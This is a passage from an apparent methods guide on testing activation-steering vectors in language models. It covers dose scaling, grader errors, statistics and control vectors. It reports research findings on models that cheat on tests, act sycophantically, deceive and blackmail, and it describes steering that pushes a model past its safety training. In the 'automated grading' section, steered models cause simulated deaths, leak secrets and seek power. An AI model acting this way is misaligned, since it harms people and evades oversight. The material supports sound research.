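A direction consists of thousands of numbers, so it can easily fit chance features of the examples used to find it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied models that give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user pushes back, for example by asking "Are you sure?" They looked for a direction that separates cases where the model gave in from cases where it held firm. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case of giving in lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen case of holding firm. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

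In a pilot with 52 cases from 13 questions, the direction Aamir and Bin Adil built for Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.81 on the same cases they had built it from. Activations in this model have 1,536 numbers, and with so few cases, a difference of averages will separate almost any two groups, including groups formed at random. When they left out one question at a time, built the direction from the others, and tested it on the missing question, the score fell to 0.53. They left out whole questions because different pushbacks on one question share most of their text. For the file-deleting agent, this would mean holding out whole tasks, since two runs of the same task are nearly identical.

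They also repeated the procedure with shuffled labels, to see what score meaningless labels produce, and ran it on a difference they knew existed, whether the user had pushed back at all. The second check scored 1.000 in both models, so the method could find a real direction. On the full data, the best scores were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama-3.2-1B, below the pass mark of 0.70 they had set before testing, so they did not go on to steer.

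A direction that separates held-out prompts well is worth sweeping, but it may still fail to steer. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied whether models notice that a user who shares something they made wants recognition and not a critique. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, a classifier could tell the two kinds of message apart perfectly. Steering with the difference between their average activations at that layer did not produce the intended change, but steering with a logistic-regression direction at layer 30 did.

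### Set the doses in units of activation size

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured the average norm of the residual stream at the layers they steered. It was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. A coefficient of 10 is therefore 29% of the norm in Llama and 0.6% in Qwen.

Using raw coefficients can lead to mistakes. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used vectors for roles such as "Skeptic" to make models less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes). In one test on Qwen 3 32B, they left the random-vector control at a default coefficient of 2,000 from the settings for Gemma 2 27B. That was ten times the dose of the role vectors, and the model produced only repetitive non-answers. They acknowledge that the test was not a matched control.

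A steering strength given as a percentage of the norm should also state which tokens the norm was averaged over and how many layers were steered. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's average norm of 1,577 covers the prompt tokens. The average over the tokens the Qwen model wrote was about 840, so a coefficient of 1,000 is 63% of the prompt norm but 119% of the norm for the model's own tokens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses strengths of 4%, 8% and 12% of the median norm but adds the vector at six layers, so the total steering is stronger than those percentages suggest.

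The doses should include zero, run with the same code and prompts as the others, and values on both sides of it. One of the features that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen swept had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because it was active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked Qwen3-1.7B questions about its identity and counted disclaimers:

| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
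|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Subtracting the feature removes disclaimers, but so does adding it. At +500, a contemplative, philosophical voice often replaced them. A sweep over negative values alone would have supported the label.

Steering may also be harder in one direction of a sweep than in the other. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) found it easy to steer a calm passage of prose towards stormy but harder to steer a stormy one towards calm.

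*Breaking Bad* needed a second task because the cheating rate on the first had no room to rise. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* deals with the same problem by using two sets of prompts. The unsteered model produced the marker that the study tracks in 98.1% of its answers to benchmark questions and 4.4% of its answers to ordinary chat messages, so the study measures decreases on the benchmark questions and increases on the chat messages.

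A researcher can set the largest dose from text quality alone, before looking at the behavior. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) samples 20 answers at a given strength and treats the strength as too high if more than one falls below a coherence threshold. Twenty answers is a small sample for this purpose, because a strength that pushes 10% of answers below the threshold would still pass 39% of the time.

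### Why the best setting exaggerates the effect

Suppose a vector has no effect, and the agent deletes files without approval in 18% of runs at every setting. A researcher tries 33 combinations of layer and strength, with 60 runs each. The measured rates will vary around 18% by chance, with a standard error of about 5 points, and the highest of the 33 will typically be about 28%. If she reports only that setting, she will report a 10-point effect that doesn't exist. If the vector has a real effect, picking the highest rate will overstate it for the same reason.

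Searches of this size are common. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tried 11 groups of layers at 3 strengths, which is 33 settings for each direction and sign. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* tried 224. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) chose the layer and strength with the best trait score on only five questions. This is a reasonable way to find a setting that works, but a fair estimate of the effect requires measuring the rate at that setting again on new prompts.

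For two models, Kwon chose the layer and coefficient on half of the items and measured the results on the other half. The share of replies that respected the user's wish rose from 70% to 100% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 53% to 87% in Llama-3.1-8B. For four other models, Kwon reports choosing the layer on the same items used for the results.

Kelkar and colleagues also tuned coefficients on half of their questions. They did this five times with different random splits, took the most common choice, and tested it on three further splits. The two halves of each split were separate, but 18 to 22 of the 150 test questions in each split had appeared in the tuning half of another split. They report this overlap but have not measured its effect. Dividing the questions once, before any tuning, would have prevented the overlap.

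Running many tests produces false positives even if the researcher reports every test. Kelkar and colleagues use Holm's correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests, the smallest must fall below 0.05/m to count as significant, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, applies this kind of correction to every comparison in the table.

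### How graders misread broken text

Broken text usually counts as the absence of a behavior when a grader looks for its presence, as with the model too damaged to write a blackmail letter, but it counts as success when the grader looks for the absence of something. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, so it checks coherence alongside every figure to catch gibberish that would raise the attack rate.

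This error can be large. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports an intervention that reduced refusals of harmful requests from 97% to under 2%. A grader with only two categories, refusal and compliance, would have counted nearly all the answers as compliance. The study's three-category grader classified 42% of the answers as bypassing refusal and 56% as broken text.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured a false peak of this kind when they swept a feature labeled "metaphysical questions" and counted answers with philosophical vocabulary. The rate rose from 49% at zero to 51% at +500, then fell to 1% at +1000, which looks like an inverted U. But 89% of the answers at +1000 were loops or strings of unrelated words, so the decline isn't evidence of how the feature relates to philosophy.

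Each response should therefore get one of three labels: behavior present, behavior absent, or broken. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gave its judge model a similar choice, and the judge agreed with a human annotator on 94% of a sample. Some studies drop the broken responses instead. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) removed about 24% of its data at one layer of Gemma-2 this way. Dropping them changes the denominator at each dose. If 80 of 200 runs are broken and 60 of the others contain an unapproved deletion, the failure rate is 30% of all runs but 50% of the coherent ones. The coherent runs may also come mostly from easier tasks. Reporting all three counts lets readers calculate either rate.

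### Detecting broken text

Simple rules miss much of the damage steering does to answers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's first detector flagged very short answers, a word repeated six times in a row, and long runs of one character. In the disclaimer sweep, it flagged none of the answers at +500, but only 12 of the 96 were free of recycled phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. One answer kept returning to "I ponder on the nature of self-examination". Comparing the variety of words with that in unsteered answers to the same prompts exposed the problem.

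Another common check measures how probable the steered text is according to the unsteered model. Herbster and colleagues calculate this alongside a coherence score, and choose strengths that keep coherence at 90% or more of its normal level. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen warn that the probability check can favor the wrong text, because repeated phrases are easy to predict and score well, while a fluent answer in a new style scores poorly.

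When a second language model scores coherence, its instructions should separate coherence from the behavior being steered. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) tells its judge to ignore whether the steering worked and not to lower the score because an answer is harmful. Otherwise the judge might give a well-written threat a low coherence score because it is a threat, and the harmful behavior would seem to appear only in incoherent text.

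### Graders also misread fluent text

Aamir and Bin Adil first marked an answer as correct if it contained the correct word. A model could therefore give in by writing "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" and still be marked correct. Switching to a judge model raised the measured rate of giving in by about 18 points in Qwen and 24 in Llama. With the first version of the judge, 190 of 200 verdicts were recorded as CORRECT and none as INCORRECT, which was implausible for such a small model. The program reading the verdicts searched for the word "CORRECT", which also occurs inside "INCORRECT", so it counted both verdicts as CORRECT.

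Errors that change with the dose are more serious than errors that stay the same at every dose, which move the whole curve up or down but often leave its general shape alone. Kelkar and colleagues asked Qwen about 16 factual claims and scored the answers by keywords. The unsteered model got 12 and the model steered against sycophancy got 9, so steering seemed to make it less accurate. But an AI reviewer that read the saved answers found that both had given the correct fact all 16 times. The keyword scorer had labeled some correct answers as hedging or refusals, more often when the model was steered.

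*SARSteer* (2025) shows how a judge could produce such an error in a safety test. Human annotators who did not know the judge's labels checked 500 responses and found that the judge had labeled 43 safe responses unsafe and 3 unsafe responses safe. All 43 began with a clear refusal, then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested an alternative. If steering made a model explain its refusals more often, this judge would report a rise in harmful answers. A human should therefore check a sample of responses at the largest dose as well as at zero. *ORBIT* (2026) rescored its results with a judge from a different company's model family. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.78 for the behavior and 0.86 for coherence, although both judges may make the same errors.

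### What steering costs in text quality

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) measured the side effects of steering on a realistic task, summarizing articles and conversations. They steered 13 open models towards a topic, positive or negative sentiment, toxic language, or simpler or more complex wording. They tested 11 strengths from −5 to 5, where 1 is the average difference in activations between contrasting example texts, and usually used 250 articles per setting.

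Quality fell substantially in all the models when the steering strength exceeded about 2 in either direction. The models first invented facts that suited the steering, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with it. Larger models withstood stronger steering. Asking for the same properties in the prompt had little effect on quality.

Coherence checks can miss invented facts, because *Beyond Linear Steering* and *ORBIT* instruct their judges to ignore factual errors. A fluent summary full of false statements can get a high score. A sweep therefore also needs a test with known answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* accepts a setting only if accuracy on benchmark questions stays within 5 points of the unsteered model.

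Toxicity was the hardest property to induce. In Llama 3 8B, quality dropped sharply above a steering strength of 1, but toxic language appeared only at 2 and above, so steering alone never made the model toxic while leaving it otherwise intact. Combining steering with a prompt that encouraged toxicity did produce toxic summaries without a complete breakdown in quality. Braun and colleagues suggest that very strong steering gets past the model's safety training by pushing activations outside their usual range. This matters for sweeps on harmful behavior generally, since safety training suppresses many of the behaviors researchers want to study.

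### How many samples does each dose need?

If the true failure rate is p, the rate measured in n independent runs has a standard error of

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 60 runs and a rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/60), or about 6.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so a measured 50% is compatible with true rates from about 37% to 63%.

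To compare two doses, a researcher can calculate in advance how many runs she needs. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that if the difference is real, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. For true rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of runs at each dose is

n = [ 1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

For rates of 5% and 10%, the two terms in the brackets are 0.730 and 0.312. The square of their sum is about 1.086, and dividing by 0.05² and rounding up gives 435 runs at each dose.

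| True rates at the two doses | Runs needed at each dose |
|---|---|
| 18% and 37% | 86 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,565 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 |
| 0.1% and 0.4% | about 4,350 |

The first row is for the file-deleting agent at α = 0 and α = 0.1, so 200 runs were plenty. Rare failures require far more runs, so it helps to find prompts on which the unsteered model fails fairly often.

### Testing for a trend

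Comparing doses two at a time wastes information, because a steady rise across five doses is stronger evidence than the gap between any two of them. The Cochran–Armitage test uses all the doses together. Suppose the researcher runs five evenly spaced doses with 60 runs each and sees a modest rise:

| Dose step s | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures x out of 60 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 15 |

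She multiplies each count by its step and adds the results: −14 − 7 + 0 + 12 + 30 = 21. With no trend, this sum would average zero, with a standard deviation of √( p̄(1 − p̄) · n · Σs² ), where p̄ is the overall failure rate, here 17%. That comes to √(0.141 × 60 × 10) = 9.2, so z = 21/9.2 = 2.3, for a p-value of about 0.02. Comparing only the two doses with the largest gap, 7 failures against 15, gives a p-value of about 0.06.

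Fitting a straight line in log-odds gives nearly the same test and also estimates the slope. With either test, the researcher still has to compare the slope with those of norm-matched controls.

A trend test can also mislead when the curve bends. Applied to the disclaimer counts above, it gives z = −2.8, a clear downward trend, even though the most important feature of the curve is that disclaimers become rarer in both directions. The researcher should plot every dose, and can add an α² term to the statistical model to test for a bend. She should also fix the range of doses for the test in advance, based on where the output stays coherent, because cutting off the doses where the curve turns would produce a trend.

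### Repeated samples from one prompt

These formulas assume independent runs, and 20 answers to the same prompt aren't independent. If one task almost always leads the agent to delete files, the twentieth run of that task adds little to the first nineteen. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from the average score of each question. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the correction that survey statisticians use, the design effect:

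DEFF = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of samples per prompt, and the correlation ρ measures how alike answers to one prompt are, from 0 if the prompt makes no difference to 1 if it determines the answer. With 20 prompts, 20 samples of each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 19 = 6.7, so the 400 runs carry as much information as about 60 independent runs (400/6.7). For a rate near 50%, the standard error is therefore 6.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 from the simple formula. Even unlimited sampling of those 20 prompts would give no more information than 67 independent runs, so new prompts are usually a better use of computing time.

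One remedy is to draw prompts at random with replacement, each with all its answers, recalculate the rate, and repeat this many times to see how much it varies. For Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's rate of 87.5% at zero steering, based on 12 answers to each of 8 prompts, the simple interval was 79% to 93%. Resampling prompts widened it to 77% to 97%. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that such methods need about 50 groups to be reliable, so an interval from 8 prompts may still be too narrow.

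Using the same prompts at every dose lets researchers calculate the difference between doses within each prompt, which removes much of the variation between easy and hard prompts from the estimate. The effect itself can still differ from one prompt to the next.

### Three sweeps from 2026

Kwon's sweep produced a rising curve. Zolfaghari's results in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) did not support a conclusion. Usman ran a small pilot in *Under Pressure* (2026).

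| | Kwon | Zolfaghari | Usman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Respecting a wish for recognition | Giving wrong answers | Choosing a shortcut |
| Doses | 0, 0.5 and 1 × norm (1.5 excluded) | −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 × norm | −4, 0 and 4, not scaled |
| Sample per dose | 60 messages | 60 questions | 4 prompts |
| Check on broken text | Automatic, every reply | Reading five examples per dose | None; reads option probabilities |
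| Conclusion | The direction affects the behavior | None about cause | Suggestive only |

In Kwon's main sweep, the share of replies that respected the user's wish rose from 65% to 82% and then 98%. A trend test on these counts gives z = 4.7, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. Kwon excluded the coefficient of 1.5 because the replies became incoherent there, and reported the exclusion. Three human raters, who did not know which replies came from the steered model, found a similar rise in a subset of replies, from 71% to 100%.

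The curve is good evidence that the direction influences this behavior in Qwen2.5-3B, but it has only two steered doses. The larger adds a vector as long as the average activation, and the model may never reach such a state without steering. The replies were also short. When Kwon allowed 100 tokens, the small model often drifted back to offering feedback, and the gap between steering towards and away from recognition shrank from 14 of 24 messages to 4.

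Zolfaghari trained honest and dishonest versions of five models, and a classifier could separate their activations almost perfectly. Zolfaghari then added the direction between the two sets of activations to the honest models and measured how often they answered wrongly. In six of the seven runs, the error rates at the two ends of the sweep differed by 2 to 5 points, less than the standard error of about 9 points for such a difference. In the other run, on Llama-3.1-8B, they differed by 25 points, but most of the steered examples were repeated fragments.

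The grader compared each answer's embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning) with those of a correct and an incorrect reference, a method that is unreliable on gibberish. In six of the seven runs the error rate was higher at both ends than at zero, as expected if a strong push in either direction damages the model. Zolfaghari rightly drew no causal conclusion. The data don't rule out an effect either, because the smallest nonzero dose was already as large as the activation itself. Zolfaghari proposes testing smaller steps.

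Usman built a direction from the difference between coding conversations with a pressuring message and those with a calm one. On four two-option questions, adding the pressure direction to the 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 raised the probability of the shortcut from 52% to 59%, and steering toward calm lowered it to 45%. The effects reversed in the 0.8-billion-parameter model, where pressure lowered the probability from 16% to 12% and calm raised it to 27%.

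Four prompts are too few for either result to reach statistical significance across prompts. Even if all four moved in the same direction, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.125. The coefficient of 4 was also a different dose in each model. The gap between the average pressured and calm activations was 18 in the larger model and 34 in the smaller, so steering covered 22% of the gap in the larger model and 12% in the smaller. Usman calls the results suggestive and recommends a larger set of prompts.

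### What a report of a sweep should state

- The examples behind the direction, and whether any of them share a question or task with the test prompts.
- The layers and tokens steered, and how many directions, layers and strengths the researchers tried before settling on these.
- Every coefficient, including zero, negative values and any excluded ones with the reason, as a fraction of a norm whose calculation the report explains.
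- The number of prompts and the number of samples per prompt at each dose.
- The share of responses at each dose that showed the behavior, did not show it, or were broken, plus accuracy on an unrelated task.
- The grader's instructions, and its agreement with human labels at zero and at the largest dose.
- The slope in log-odds, with an interval that treats prompts as the unit, and the test chosen in advance.
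- The same results for norm-matched control vectors.

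## Is the effect specific to this direction?

As the researcher adds more of her "permission" vector, the file-deleting agent makes more unapproved deletions. The vector therefore influences deletion, but this doesn't establish that the agent deletes files because it assumes it has permission. Three other explanations fit the same curve, and under any of them "permission" may be the wrong name for the vector. Adding any vector of that size might make the agent careless. The vector might overlap with another direction, such as one for haste, that causes the deletions. Or it might change many behaviors at once, including deletion.

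### Random vectors

To test whether other directions would have the same effect, the researcher repeats the sweep with a control vector of the same norm as the steering vector. The simplest control is a random vector with entries drawn from a normal distribution.

One such vector isn't enough, because random vectors differ in their effects. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, count the number k of B control vectors whose effect is at least as large as that of the vector under test, and calculate

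p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

The lowest possible p-value is 0.5 with one control vector and 0.17 with 5, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. Luo and colleagues first planned 100 vectors of each of three kinds, found that this was too few to ever meet their threshold of 0.01 after correction for multiple tests, and increased the number to 320.

Steering along a random vector can have much of the effect of steering along the chosen direction. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) compares the drop in accuracy from steering along a classifier's direction with the average drop from 20 random vectors. The classifier's direction had 10.8 times the effect on synthetic text, 2.7 times on a sentiment benchmark, and only 1.3 times on a harder benchmark with three categories.

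*The Confidence Manifold* compared a learned direction for correct answers with two random controls in six models. It varied the steering strength along each direction and measured the error rate on 617 held-out questions about common misconceptions. One control was a random vector, and the other was the same vector made orthogonal to the learned direction by subtracting the part that lies along it. The table shows how many percentage points the error rate fell between the two ends of each sweep.

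| Model | Unsteered error rate | Learned | Random | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 56% | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 72% | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65% | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59% | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57% | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The learned direction moved the error rate by 6.8 points on average, and the controls typically moved it by less than 2. The gap is clear for the two Qwen2 models and Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma, however, both controls moved the error rate further than the learned direction did, and with the opposite sign. The standard error of these changes is about 2.8 points if we treat the two ends of a sweep as independent samples, so Gemma's effect could easily be noise.

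The researchers measure specificity as the learned vector's effect minus that of a random orthogonal vector. Gemma scores 7.3 points on this measure, more than either of the two larger Llama models. But the sign of a random vector is arbitrary. If the researchers had drawn the opposite vector, its effect would probably have been about +4.5, and Gemma's specificity would have been −1.7. Comparing the absolute sizes of the effects over many random draws avoids this problem.

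The random and orthogonal columns also amount to a single control. Activations in Qwen2-7B have 3,584 dimensions, so a random vector's component along the learned vector is typically about 1/60 of its length. Subtracting that component to make the random vector orthogonal barely changes it. The two controls also moved the error rate in the same direction in all six models.

### Matching the disturbance instead of the length

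Two vectors of equal length can affect a model by very different amounts, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. A random vector may therefore have too little effect to be a fair comparison. Luo and colleagues adjusted each vector's coefficient until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount, measured by KL divergence.

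One experiment tested a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes. Random vectors that disturbed the model equally had, on average, 26.5% of the vector's effect. Under the first-order argument this average would be zero, so the result suggests that disturbing the model in almost any direction made its answers look less sycophantic.

Still, none of the 320 random vectors matched the real one's effect. Subtracting the real vector moved the score almost as far in the opposite direction as adding it did (−3.9, compared with +4.2), which a general disturbance wouldn't do.

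Random vectors are also weak controls because they mostly point along directions in which the model's activations vary little. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore draws control vectors from a distribution with the same variances and correlations as the activations. Luo and colleagues used a similar control, mixing the eight directions along which activations varied most. Their control was much harder to beat, because the strongest 5% of its vectors had effects above 3.8, compared with 2.3 for random vectors.

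### Shuffled labels

A shuffled-label control tests the procedure that produced the vector. The researcher keeps her pairs of stories but flips a coin for each pair to decide which story is labeled "approved" and which "pending". She then averages the differences and scales the result as before. If vectors built this way cause as many deletions as the real one, the labels contributed little, and something else about the stories or the fitting procedure explains the effect.

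Luo and colleagues found that 4 of their 320 shuffled vectors did at least as well as the real one. After correction, p was 0.016, which missed their threshold. But many of the shuffled vectors pointed in a similar direction to the real one. A quarter had a cosine above 0.5 with it, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. The four that did at least as well had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

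Suppose, for example, that four pairs give the differences (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, 2) and (10, −2). Their average is (10, 0). If the coin reverses only the last pair, the average becomes (5, 1). That vector is about half as long but points almost the same way (cosine 0.98), so scaling it back up nearly restores the original. When the differences mostly lie along one line, shuffling mainly changes the vector's length and sign.

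A strong result from a shuffled vector therefore doesn't prove that the labels are meaningless. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines along with the p-value, which requires no further runs of the model.

Pooling all 960 control vectors, they also measured how the effect depends on agreement with the real vector:

| Cosine with the real vector | 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
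| Share of the real vector's effect | 29% | 73% | 85% | 91% | 97% |

A vector with only a small cosine similarity to the real one produces most of the effect. Outperforming random vectors therefore shows that a direction is roughly right, but not that it's the one the model uses. The table covers one behavior at one layer of one model, and the groups of vectors it pools differ in more than their cosine similarity to the real vector.

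### Removing the overlap with another direction

If the researcher suspects that haste does the work, she can build a haste direction u and subtract the part of her permission vector v that lies along it:

v′ = v − ((v · u) / (u · u)) u

For example, if v = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), then v′ = (0, 4). She then repeats the sweep with v′. If the deletions stop increasing, the haste component was responsible. If they keep increasing, this haste direction isn't needed for the increase.

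*Behavioral Couplings*, published in October 2026, applies the test to links between behaviors that the researchers created deliberately. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictitious characters who each had two unrelated behaviors. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from keeping human friends. Another loves quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity, and a third prefers owls and acacia trees. After this training, the model showed none of the characters' behaviors.

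The researchers then fine-tuned the model on just one behavior of each pair, such as the rubber-duck style. The other behavior appeared in 49 to 93% of answers, although no example in the second round of training contained it. It never appeared when the model hadn't been trained on the documents. Fine-tuning on a similar behavior that the documents didn't mention, such as explaining science like a teacher, produced the other behavior in at most 10% of answers.

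Steering showed the same links. In a test called cross-steering, the researchers built a vector for the first behavior of each pair, added it to the model that had read the documents, and counted the answers that showed the second behavior. The second behavior appeared in up to 60% of answers for acacia trees, 90% for conquering humanity and 70% for discouraging friendships. In a model that had not read the documents, it stayed at 0% at every layer and steering strength tested.

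A researcher who swept the rubber-duck vector and counted only answers that discouraged friendships could mistake it for a direction for isolating people. The second behavior still reached 70%, 80% and 60% after the researchers removed its direction from the first behavior's vector to test the natural explanation, that the two vectors overlap.

Each of these percentages comes from ten answers, so 60% and 70% differ by a single answer. Reporting only the highest rate found over 32 layers and several strengths also exaggerates the percentages, but it can't explain the contrast with 0% in the model without the documents, which went through a similar search.

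The projection test removes only one estimated direction at one layer. Later layers can turn the rubber-duck signal into the friendship behavior even if the two vectors are perpendicular at the steered layer, and a second direction for the same behavior could remain. If the effect persists after the removal, that rules out the simplest kind of overlap but doesn't show how the two behaviors are connected.

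### Shifting many behaviors at once

To find out whether a steering vector changes more than the behavior it is named for, researchers have to measure other behaviors too. In *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark formerly called SteeringControl, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered for harmfulness, hallucination or bias, then measured the effects on 17 datasets covering seven areas of safety and ability.

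They summarize the side effects with a score called entanglement, the square root of the average squared change over all datasets outside the target area. Social behaviors, such as sycophancy and trying to prolong conversations, changed the most, by up to 76%. Reasoning changed by less than 2%. Some side effects had no obvious connection to the target. For example, steering against hallucination made Gemma-2-2B's political answers more left-leaning and Llama-3.1-8B's more right-leaning.

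The side effects also depended on how strongly the intervention disturbed the model. By default, Siu and colleagues discarded settings that changed the model's output too much on ordinary prompts. When they dropped this filter, entanglement often more than doubled.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering vectors built for other purposes can weaken a model's safety behavior as a side effect.

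Side effects don't refute the claim that the direction influences the behavior, and some are expected if the direction is named correctly. An agent that believes it has permission should also send emails and spend money more freely, but it shouldn't get worse at arithmetic or start flattering the user. The researcher should list the side effects she does and doesn't expect before she runs the tests, because almost any pattern of side effects can be made to fit a name afterwards.

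Luo and colleagues tested their anti-sycophancy vector on 64 facts, with two prompts for each: one in which the user gets the fact wrong and one in which the user is right. They tested two models with two scoring methods each. Steering improved the score in all four cases when the user was wrong, but in three of them it also lowered the score when the user was right. In those three cases, the vector seems to have made the models contradict users, which looks like honesty if every user in the test is mistaken.

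### The "automated grading" vector

All three rival explanations could apply to a September 2026 experiment, *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts, telling Qwen3.6-27B in one prompt of each pair that a script would check its answer and in the other that a person would evaluate it. They took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt and added the resulting vector at every token in layer 36.

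Steering towards the script made the model more likely to cause a person's death in one simulated scenario and to leak company secrets in another. The model also sought more power and killed more often in text adventure games, gave more false answers to questions about common misconceptions, and scored lower on agreeableness. Steering towards the human grader mostly had the opposite effects.

However, steering towards the script reduced deception and manipulation in the games and slightly reduced blackmail. Steering towards the human grader increased sycophancy and, in one coding benchmark, cheating. The vector therefore doesn't simply add misalignment. The researchers suggest that it brings out a different persona that treats the task as a game to win. They also consider a simpler possibility, that the vector gives the model information about which answers will score well, but this doesn't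 easily explain why the model would become more willing to kill.

A reader pointed out that the prompts changed two things at once. A script checks whether an answer is correct, while a person rates how good it is. The reader wrote new prompts for all four combinations:

| | Marks the answer correct or incorrect | Rates overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | MC | MQ |
| Human | HC | HQ |

The average of MC − HC and MQ − HQ gives a direction for who grades, and the average of MC − MQ and HC − HQ gives a direction for the criterion. The two add up to the original contrast, MC − HQ. Their cosines with the original vector were 0.66 and 0.76, so the vector was a nearly even mixture of them. The reader then removed each direction's overlap with the other and steered with what remained, along with one norm-matched random vector. The table shows results at strengths −0.1 and +0.1. Its last column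 shows how far the model favors the stated grading rule over the general quality of its answer.

| Vector | Causes a death | Leaks secrets | Reward-hacking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% → 88% | 72% → 88% | 13 → 23 |
| Who grades | 72% → 72% | 72% → 72% | 12 → 23 |
| By what criterion | 56% → 78% | 50% → 92% | 18 → 15 |
| Random | 66% → 72% | 78% → 62% | 18 → 17 |

The harmful actions depended on the grading criterion, while the reward hacking, the lower truthfulness and most of the personality changes came mainly from the "who grades" component. The name "automated grading" had covered two components with different effects.

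The random vector had almost no effect on reward hacking, truthfulness or personality, so the size of the perturbation doesn't explain those results. The evidence for a direction-specific effect is weaker in the agent scenarios. At ±0.1, the random vector changed the leaking rate by 16 points, as much as the original vector did, though in the opposite direction. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 runs each and a standard error of 8 or 9 points for these differences. The 34-point change in the death scenario is much larger than the random vector's 6, but the original vector's effect on leaking is no larger than a random vector can produce.

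At ±0.3, the random vector changed the leaking rate by 46 points, from 94% to 48%, compared with 58 points for the original vector. The reader concluded that the agent tests were reliable only at the smaller strength, but even that is uncertain with only one random vector.

The reader also compared the original vector with directions for ruthlessness, exploiting loopholes and anxiety. All the cosines were 0.02 or less, so the vector doesn't contain an obvious "bad behavior" component. Given the results in *Behavioral Couplings*, these low cosines don't rule out a learned link between being marked by a machine and behaving ruthlessly.

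In reply, the researchers built another control vector from the difference between saying nothing about grading and saying that a human would grade. Steering away from the human grader with this vector didn't increase harmful actions in the agent scenarios. The effect therefore seems to come from thinking about a script rather than forgetting about a person.

### Different vectors with the same effect

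Passing all these controls wouldn't show that a vector represents the concept it is named after. To first order, the effect of a small dose depends only on the vector's dot product with the gradient g. In the earlier example, where g was (2, −1), the vector (0.6, 0.8) gave a dot product of 0.4. The vectors (0.2, 0) and (0, −0.4) give the same value, even though they are perpendicular to each other. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the vectors with the same small-dose effect fill a space of 4,095 dimensions, so a curve for one behavior can't identify one of them.

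Measuring more behaviors helps, because each has its own gradient. But Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that even all of the model's outputs together may not be enough. Let J be the table of numbers that says how much each token's score changes when each entry of the activation changes. A small steering vector v then changes the scores by Jv. If some vector v₀ has no effect on any score, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

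J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Adding v₀ to the steering vector v changes its direction but leaves every output the same. The same is true of any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v. The proof applies to small doses, and it requires v₀ to have no effect on any prompt, even though J differs from prompt to prompt.

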